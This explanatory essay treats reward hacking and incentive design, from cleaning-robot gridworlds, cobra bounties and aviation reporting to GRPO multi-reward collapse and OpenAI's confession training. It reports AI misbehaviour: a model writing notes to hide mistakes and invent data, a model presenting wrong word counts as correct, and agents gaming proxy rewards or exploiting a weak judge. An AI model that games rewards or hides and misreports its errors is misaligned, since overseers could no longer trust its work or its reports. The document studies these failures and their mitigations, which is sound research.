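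Managers could have encouraged honesty by punishing admitted mistakes less than failures nobody had warned them about. About 35% did so, while 49% punished admitted mistakes more. Sloof and colleagues contrast this with a 1997 theory by the economists Steven Levitt and Christopher Snyder, in which the best contract pays more to someone who warns early of failure than to someone whose project continues and then fails. Such a contract works only if the employer commits to it in advance. The reward for warning must also be limited, because workers who earned too much by admitting mistakes would start to invent them or make them on purpose.

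### A robot that covers the dirt

A trained agent may hide a defect even when nobody would punish it for reporting one, because hiding takes fewer steps than fixing. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small simulation to show this. A robot moves in four directions around a grid of 25 squares, four of which contain dirt and one a disposal bin. It can vacuum up the dirt on its square or cover it with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and it empties itself by vacuuming at the bin.

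The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares where no dirt is visible, including squares with a rug. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24, because the sensor never counts the bin. In training, the robot earns 1 whenever the count rises by 1. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

The robot therefore earns the proxy reward as soon as it picks up dirt, and delivering the dirt earns nothing more. The only advantage of delivery is that the robot can then pick up another unit. Covering dirt raises the count by as much as picking it up, takes one action and lets the robot go straight to the next dirty square.

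Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and delivered nothing, with a sensor count of 24. The other took dirt to the bin and delivered 3.6 units, with nearly the same sensor count, 23.9 on average.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action, for 500 runs of 40 steps. Its only rewards were the sensor's reward and small extra rewards for moving towards dirt or the bin. The final policy reached a count of 23, covered two units and delivered none, so its true reward was 0.

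A designer who saw this might penalise covering. With a penalty of 2, covering a unit of dirt would earn 1 - 2 = -1, so the robot would have no reason to do it. But it could still pick up one unit, earn 1 and never go to the bin. Or it could deliver three units, pick up the fourth and stop, since the last delivery would earn nothing. Keeping dirt instead of delivering it wastes at most one unit per run, because the robot cannot carry more. A robot with a larger dust bag could pick up everything and deliver nothing.

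Osei therefore defined a penalty for both. The robot loses 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the run ends. The table shows what each unit of dirt then contributes.

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
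| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives Osei's identity for a whole run:

proxy = true + cost

If the cost covered only rugs, the third row would read 1 = 0 + 0, and the identity would fail. With the full cost, stopping each run before the cost exceeds K guarantees that the true reward is at least the proxy reward minus K. Osei proves this but trained an agent with a penalty of twice the cost instead of such a limit.

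Because proxy = true + cost, a designer who can measure the cost can also calculate the true reward. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward, as in real settings where nobody can measure it, but the repair requires a designer who has enough information to calculate it. The repair works because someone now checks under the rugs and inside the robot, which in the factory would mean an inspector who found every hidden defect. The identity also depends on each unit of dirt having exactly one of these outcomes, and Osei does not expect the identity to hold automatically in more complicated environments.

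With the penalty, the final policy again reached a count of 23, but the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei describes this policy as free of both kinds of gaming and attributes the undelivered dirt to inefficient movement. The reported figures contradict this. The proxy reward rose by 3 and the true reward was 2. Because the robot covered nothing, the difference of 1 can only come from a unit that it picked up and never delivered.

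Discounting also weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt, because it makes later rewards and penalties count for less. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts for about 0.98, slightly less than the reward of 1 for picking up the dirt. Early in a run, the robot therefore still gains by picking up dirt that never reaches the bin, although it would gain more by delivering it.

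The first agent's figures are also inconsistent. A count of 23 is 3 more than the starting count, but Osei reports a rise of 2 when checking the identity. Two covered units and one that the robot kept would explain the difference.

The comparison between the two agents does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent also trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent even though the penalty was still in force. The demonstrations were evidently essential, but Osei did not train an agent with demonstrations and no penalty. Both agents were also trained and tested on a single layout. The experiment shows clearly that an agent can learn to cover dirt,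 but it is weaker evidence that the repair works.

### Reports that carry no penalty

Aviation regulators have long tried to make sure that people don't suffer for reporting problems honestly. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, says the scheme followed a 1974 airline crash that revealed how little information people in aviation shared.

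People are reluctant to confess violations to the regulator that punishes them, so aviation safety reports go to NASA instead of the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA returns the part of the form that names the reporter and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It receives the anonymous findings and uses them to correct faults in the airspace system.

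The scheme also gives pilots a positive reason to report. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years.
- He sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it.

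In the break-even calculation, a pilot who keeps quiet about an honest mistake risks a fine F with probability p. A pilot who reports it removes that risk and loses almost nothing. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how much pilots want protection, which makes it a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. The conditions prevent a pilot from breaking a rule on purpose and escaping the penalty by reporting it.

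Language models have also hidden mistakes during training. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries contained such notes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases it disclosed were examples and did not measure how often its models misbehave.

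The company had already tested a way to reward honest reports separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) attributes much unwanted behaviour to training that combines many goals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and style, in one reward. These goals can interact to favour behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI therefore asks the model for a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties.

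A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses nothing by confessing to a shortcut. Penalising every shortcut a monitor detects would instead give the model a reason to avoid detection. The model also gains nothing by misbehaving in order to have something to confess, because an accurate report that it followed every instruction also scores well.

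OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence and presented the counts as correct, although some were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If half the answers had broken one, nearly 9% of the violations would have gone unconfessed.

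In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge in its answers, so their scores rose while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the judge. This may become less true as models get better at inventing such stories. OpenAI describes its work as a small-scale proof of concept.

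Most of the failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake. Like paid line stops, confessions therefore cannot reveal a defect that the agent has not detected.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers some evidence that honesty learned in one setting can carry over to another. Researchers trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The models then became much more likely, under questioning, to admit to hidden goals that the researchers had given them through instructions. It might be harder to get a model to admit to goals it acquired through training.

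Training a model to confess may also affect its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out that confession training changes the same weights (the numbers inside the network) that produce the main answer. Its method puts honest reporting in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model produces its main answer, so training them cannot change that answer.

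Confessions leave the original incentive to cheat in place. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare them to an anonymous tip line. They explain that a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for the bad behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2026). The FAA's waiver is stricter because it excludes deliberate violations. A designer could copy that rule and cut the reward for any answer that the model confesses was a deliberate shortcut, but the model would then lose reward by confessing. It is safer to use confessions to find and correct the reward that encouraged the shortcut, much as the FAA uses pilots' reports to correct the airspace system.

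## Rules that pay for undoing and redoing the same work

In the factory example, paying a worker more for a line stop than he loses from it would give him a reason to invent defects. The same risk arises whenever one rule rewards a repair and no rule penalises the damage. The agent can cause the damage, repair it, collect the reward and start again.

### Bounties on cobras, rats and pigs

The best-known example is the cobra effect, a name that the economist Horst Siebert coined in 2001. In the story, the British government in India offered a bounty for every dead cobra in Delhi. Hunters killed many snakes at first, but then people began to breed cobras for the bounty. When the government found out, it cancelled the bounty. The breeders released their snakes, and Delhi ended up with more wild cobras than before.

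The story makes economic sense. Breeding pays when raising a cobra costs less than the bounty, and it beats hunting when it also costs less than catching a wild cobra. Wild cobras become harder to find as hunters kill them, so the scheme's early success makes breeding more attractive.

The historical evidence is much weaker. In 2025 an investigation by the Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of cobra breeding operations or prosecutions in British India. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article that reported the breeding only as an allegation. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society looked into the rumours and concluded that breeding cobras in captivity was highly improbable. Madras did halve its bounty in 1873, from two annas to one, but because of the cost, not because of fraud. The missing records don't prove that nobody bred cobras for money, but the story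 is not good evidence of how people respond to bounties.

The evidence from Hanoi is better. In 1902 the French colonial government there offered one cent for each dead rat and accepted a severed tail as proof. Officials then began to notice live rats without tails. Rat catchers were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed. A catcher who killed the rat would have earned nothing extra and lost the chance to collect tails from its offspring.

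An animal population can grow under a bounty for reasons other than gaming. In 2007 and 2008 the US Army paid hunters at Fort Benning, Georgia, $40 for each feral pig's tail, and the number of pigs rose. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army, but a detailed study attributed the increase mainly to other causes. Hunters' bait improved the pigs' diet, so they had more young and more of the young survived. Hunters also preferred large males, whose deaths hardly slow breeding because the remaining males can each mate with many sows.

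A United Nations scheme that began in 2005 gave companies carbon credits, which they could turn into cash, for destroying polluting gases. One of the highest rates was for HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Companies made more of the refrigerant so they could destroy more of the by-product, and collected millions of dollars in credits. The extra supply also lowered the price of the refrigerant, which encouraged other firms to use it. The European Union suspended the HFC-23 credits in 2013.

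These bounties are single faulty rules by the removal test, because the bounty alone rewards breeding. The scheme lacks a second rule that charges for each new animal. A government could easily write that rule, but officials would have to find the breeders to enforce it.

### A boat and a bicycle that went in circles

Trained agents have found similar loops. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average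 it scored 20% more than human players.

The loop arises because hitting targets earns points and the game makes targets reappear. Without the points, circling would earn nothing. If the targets didn't reappear, the boat would hit three of them and then have to move along the course to find more. Circling is therefore an interaction effect, even though only the points are part of the reward. The reappearing targets are part of the environment, like the line stop in the factory. *AI Finds A Way* similarly notes that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path seems reasonable until the items reappear. It adds that the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon.

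In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

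If the goal is outside the circle, each lap brings the bicycle closer to the goal by the full diameter and then farther away by the same distance. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the agent receives a reward for 40 metres of progress per lap and no penalty for the 40 metres of retreat.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Going directly from the first position to the goal earns 106 points, but with no discounting and no time limit, an agent that keeps moving back and forth eventually earns more.

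The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for each backward move. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### What a loop is worth when rewards are discounted

Discounting puts a ceiling on what a loop can earn, but the loop can still be the best policy. Suppose a cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 1 whenever it picks up a piece of dirt, and dropping the dirt costs nothing. If it picks up the dirt once and keeps it, its return is 1. If it picks up and drops the dirt on alternate steps, its return is

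1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + ... = 1/(1 - 0.81)

or about 5.3. The floor is no cleaner at the end.

The designer might try to make delivery more rewarding than the loop by adding a reward of 10 for putting the dirt in a bin. If the robot reaches the bin five steps after the pick-up, its return is 1 + 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 6.9, which is higher than the return from the loop. If the bin is ten steps away, the return from delivery is only about 4.5, and the robot does better by picking up and dropping the dirt forever. A reward that works in a small test room can therefore fail in a larger one.

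### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Engineers use the term reward shaping for adding rewards that guide an agent towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s) called its potential. States closer to success usually get a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s', the designer adds

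F = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it was optimal without it.

The reason is that the added rewards cancel along any path. Suppose the agent passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on. Its added rewards, discounted to the start, are

[γΦ(s1) - Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) - Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) - Φ(s2)] + ...

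The first bracket adds γΦ(s1) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s2) and the third takes it away. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γ^T Φ(sT) - Φ(s0)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks towards zero as T grows. The total then approaches -Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. The agent gains nothing by looping, because it would collect the same total on a direct route. If a run can end, the designer should set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise the agent could gain by choosing where or when to stop.

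In the cleaning example, let the potential be 0 when the robot is empty-handed and 10/9, about 1.11, when it is carrying dirt. The robot still earns 0.9 × 10/9 = 1 as soon as it picks up the dirt. It now loses 1.11 when it drops the dirt or puts it in the bin, and 0.11 for each step it spends carrying it. The table shows the return from each behaviour, including the 10 for delivery.

| What the robot does | 1 for each pick-up | Potential-based reward |
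|---|---|---|
| Picks up the dirt and keeps it | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and drops it on alternate steps | 5.3 | 0 |
| Delivers it 5 steps after picking it up | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Delivers it 10 steps after picking it up | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The last column shows what each behaviour would earn from the delivery reward alone. Delivery now earns more than the loop at any distance from the bin, although it is still worth less when the bin is farther away.

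Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change that does not come from a potential can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards of this kind. A designer who knows the environment has more options. In the cleaning example, a penalty of 1 for each drop would also stop the loop, because alternating would then earn about 0.53, less than the robot gets by keeping the dirt.

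If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its only purpose is to help the agent find that policy sooner. The ideal potential for a state is the highest return the agent can get from there. Nobody knows that number in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one test that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and is random otherwise. The designer can estimate the remaining penalty as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away has a potential of -10. In another test, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag.

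Potential-based shaping can also fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its effect depends on the ordinary rewards and on the agent's initial estimates of what each action will return. They derive a way to make it more effective by adding the same number to every potential.

### When the original reward is already wrong

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward stays best, even if it games that reward. If OpenAI had added a potential-based reward for progress along the course to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have beaten finishing the race by the same margin. As Müller and Kudenko note, this form of shaping doesn't change how policies rank by return, so it can't move an honest policy above one that games the reward. It also couldn't have fixed Osei's cleaning robot, because the sensor's reward already favoured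 covering dirt with rugs.

DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This explanation requires an original reward for finishing the race, but according to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress around the course. Making the points for targets potential-based would have stopped the boat from circling, but if those points were its only reward, every route would then have had the same return. The designers would also have needed to reward finishing the race.

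### Collecting the reward and then undoing the result

Some penalties lead an agent to do the useful work once, collect its reward and then reverse what it has done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call this offsetting in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

They wanted to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A designer can't list everything that an agent should leave alone, so a general penalty charges for any difference between the current state of the world and some baseline state. At each step the agent receives

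r - βd

where r is the reward for the task, d measures the difference from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The weight has to be high enough that saving a few steps does not justify breaking a vase, but low enough that the agent will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, works badly when the world changes on its own. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent tries to reach a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never get back to the starting state, and some penalties count this against the agent. Under those penalties, it takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

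A better baseline for this case is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another simulation, a vase moves along the belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

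Suppose, for simplicity, that a run lasts 20 steps, there is no discounting, and the agent loses 1 for every step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. If the agent keeps the vase safe throughout, it ends with 50 - 20 = 30. If it puts the vase back and is penalised for only four steps, it ends with 50 - 4 = 46. Reducing the weight of the penalty does not help. The agent has already earned the 50 and can move the vase without losing reward, so even a tiny penalty gives it a higher total for letting the vase break.

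The penalty is at fault by the removal test, because with the penalty alone, putting the vase back would still score better than keeping it safe. But the agent would never pick up the vase without the reward of 50, so the whole sequence appears only when both terms are in force.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with several versions of the penalty. In the main version, d is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. A state N steps away scores 0.99^N, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. An intact vase incurs a penalty because the agent needs several steps to reach states in which it is broken. The table shows what agents trained with this measure did under each baseline.

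| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

On a scale where 0 means a broken vase and 1 means the best possible result, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent with a penalty based on the second baseline scored 0, even with the best of eight tested penalty weights between 0.1 and 300.

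The last baseline in the table, which Krakovna and colleagues call stepwise inaction, removes the incentive to offset. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, on the same step that it earns the reward of 50. On the next step, the baseline already has the vase off the belt, so leaving it there brings no further penalty.

Another fix is to keep the second baseline and count only whether the agent can reach a state, however long it takes. An agent that has saved the vase can still put it back, so it gets no penalty and has nothing to offset. But this version also removes the penalty for every other change the agent could reverse, even if reversing it would take a long time.

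The stepwise baseline also has drawbacks. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact on that step. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so a simple comparison never penalises the agent for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore calculate what would happen later if the agent did nothing more, once from the current state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. This requires a model that predicts how the world will change. In their experiments, they gave the agent a perfect model, and their calculation assumed that nothing happened by chance. Their exact measure also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid.

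The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to undo its side effects. A robot that opens a gate to reach its goal receives a single penalty for opening it. After that, the open gate is part of the baseline, so the robot gains nothing by closing it.

The definition of doing nothing also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with that baseline. They suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

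## Adding several rewards into one score

Krakovna and colleagues combined one reward with one penalty. Engineers who train language models often add up more terms, such as rewards for a correct answer, the required format and suitable length. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) gave these three rewards equal weight, alongside other rewards, when they trained a model to answer questions about charts. The model did better than models trained to imitate worked answers. But equal weights can also make a model worse at its main task, partly because of how training compares its answers.

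### How scores change the model

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program scores each answer on every reward and adds up the scores, usually with fixed weights.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
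4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. Training therefore reinforces a bad answer if the rest of the group scored lower.

### When two easy rewards outweigh a hard one

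Suppose accuracy, format and length each earn 1.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the right format, short enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong, in the right format, short enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, in the wrong format, too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, in the wrong format, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that a group of eight contains five tidy wrong answers with a total of 2 each, two correct answers with a total of 1 each, and one answer with a total of 0. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Each tidy wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.71, and each correct answer gets -0.71. Training therefore makes the tidy wrong answers more likely and the correct ones less likely.

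The answer that the designer wants still has the highest total, 3, but the scheme fails on questions that the model cannot yet answer both correctly and tidily. If the best it can do is a correct answer that is long and badly formatted, that answer scores 1 and a tidy guess scores 2. Removing either the format reward or the length reward would tie the two at 1, so tidy guessing on such questions is an interaction effect between those rewards.

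Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed this failure in Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They trained it with GRPO on 10,000 maths problems, using groups of eight answers, and weighted the rewards equally. The format reward required the reasoning and the answer to appear in separate labelled blocks. The length reward was 1 for answers of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, the maximum length.

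Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the sum came from the format and length rewards, which together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The gain of about 0.70 on these two easier rewards outweighed the loss of 0.17 on accuracy. The model's answers became much shorter, and most were soon well formatted but wrong.

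This makes recovery harder, because a group with no correct answer carries no information about accuracy. If all questions were equally hard, a fall in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 would raise the share of such groups from 9% to 47%. Recovery is still possible, because a correct, tidy answer among seven tidy wrong ones gets an advantage of 2.65, so training reinforces it strongly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained another small model on accuracy and length. Accuracy dropped while the model learned to keep its answers short, then recovered. Under GRPO, accuracy began to fall again after about 400 steps.

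### What the fixed weights cost

Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on three sets of competition problems, called MATH-500, AMC and AIME. The table gives average scores out of 100 before training, after training with fixed equal weights, and after training with weights that adapt to the model's progress.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
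| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

The model trained with fixed weights learned to guess and ended up much worse at maths than it had been before training. It still has a higher "overall" score in the paper than the model trained with adaptive weights, which solved far more problems. The overall score is the plain average of the other three columns, so accuracy counts for only one third of it, as it did in the fixed-weight reward.

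Accuracy fell from 86.4 to 72.0 on MATH-500, from 55.3 to 33.8 on AMC and from 26.0 to 6.8 on AIME, the hardest set. A rough calculation shows why the harder problems favoured guessing. Let q be the chance that a full attempt finishes in time, and p the chance that it finishes with the right answer. If every finished attempt also has the right format, a full attempt earns 2q + p on average, while a short guess in the right format earns 2 every time. With q and p estimated from the untrained model's length and accuracy scores, a full attempt would earn about 2.6 on MATH-500, 1.7 on AMC and 0.8 on AIME, so guessing earns more on the last two. Since accuracy also fell on MATH-500, the model seems to have started guessing even on problems where a full attempt would have earned more.

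The same failure appeared when Yuan and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for citing sources that supported them. In one case, the correct answer was "Rob Davies". The model cited the right document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

Fixed weights did improve DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started out much weaker, raising its accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9. They also worked almost as well as adaptive weights when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

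### Weights that adapt during training

The adaptive rule of Yuan and colleagues gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or not improving. For each reward, it keeps a running average μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the average, Δ. In the maths experiment, it then calculated three factors:

S = softplus(5(m - μ))

V = 1 + σ/μ

P = softplus(-5Δ)

Here m is the mean of the running averages across all the rewards. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x) is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. S is therefore high for a reward that lags behind the others, V is high for one whose scores vary widely, and P is high for one that is falling. The rule multiplies the three factors and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

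Suppose every score is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.1, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87, and format and length get about 0.07 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length criteria earns about 0.13, while a correct answer that fails both earns about 2.87.

The rule gives more weight to accuracy here only because accuracy is low. If the format reward were harder to earn, it would get more weight, whether or not the designer cared about format. A reward that stays low because its scorer is faulty would also gain weight. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid. Format compliance also suffered, with the adaptive model meeting the format requirement on only 43% of AIME answers.

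The evidence for the adaptive rule is weaker than it looks in the table. The main results come from single training runs, and the AIME set has only 30 different problems. Compared with the untrained model, the adaptive model gained the equivalent of about two problems on AIME, seven of the 83 on AMC and one of the 500 on MATH-500. The harm from fixed weights is much clearer, with a loss of 72 problems on MATH-500 alone. Average accuracy also varied with the adaptive rule's settings, from 54.5 to 60.7 across those Yuan and colleagues tried, and the worst setting left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

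The training algorithm also made a large difference. With the same fixed weights, accuracy was 54.3 under PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward, and 52.5 under GDPO, the variant of GRPO that Liu and colleagues propose. Most of the damage therefore came from combining fixed weights with GRPO.

### How a small length penalty can dominate

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, report a collapse under GRPO that the totals alone cannot explain. Their reward was

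r = c - 0.2 × L/3072

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length in tokens, up to 3,072. Even the longest correct answer earns 0.8, while a wrong answer always earns less than 0. Despite this, the model's outputs collapsed and it performed poorly. Parmas and colleagues blame interference from the length penalty, which they say can lead to degenerate short outputs.

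Such a small penalty probably had so much effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Take a group of two wrong answers, one of 3,072 tokens and one of 1,536. Their rewards are -0.2 and -0.1, so their advantages are -1 and 1. If the answers had been equally long and one had been correct, their advantages would also have been 1 and -1. So when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO pushes towards brevity as strongly as it would otherwise push towards accuracy. Cutting the penalty from 0.2 to 0.02 would not weaken this push. If shorter answers are more often wrong, such groups also become more common as training goes on.

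Parmas and colleagues avoided the collapse by applying the rewards to different answers. In each set of four, they rewarded correctness in the top two answers and penalised length in the longest two. The model solved nearly as many problems as it did without a length penalty, and extremely long answers disappeared. Their method also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the rewards.

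Leaving out the division is not a reliable fix by itself. When Liu and colleagues tried it while training a model to call software tools, none of the model's test outputs had the correct format. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. In the example with two wrong answers, a length penalty with a weight of 0.2 would contribute advantages of -0.2 and 0.2 instead of -1 and 1, before a final rescaling across the questions in the batch.

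Models can also drift towards short answers without any reward for brevity. Gulhane and Indurthi saw this in a model that answers questions about images (*Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, 2025). They added a penalty for wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group, which stopped the drift without penalising concise correct answers. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues gave their length reward a minimum as well as a maximum, so a bare guess would not earn it.

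### Sums, gates and constraints

Lowering the other weights in a weighted sum to protect accuracy can have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model already trained to reason at length, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. The effect of a reward here depends on how easy each reward is to earn, as well as on the size of the other reward, as in the multitask model.

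The two main alternatives to a fixed sum are a gate and a constraint. A gate gives the secondary reward only if the answer is correct. A constraint sets a limit, such as "at most 10% of answers may be too long", and training adjusts a penalty λ until the model meets the limit. The table shows the reward for each answer.

| Answer | Sum | Gate | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short enough | 2 | 2 | 1 |
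| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 - λ |
| Wrong but short enough | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | -λ |

When the correctness and length rewards are added together, a quick wrong guess scores as much as a correct answer that runs over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers removes that incentive, but it also leaves the model no reason to be brief on questions it cannot solve. Liu and colleagues measured both effects on AIME.

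| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

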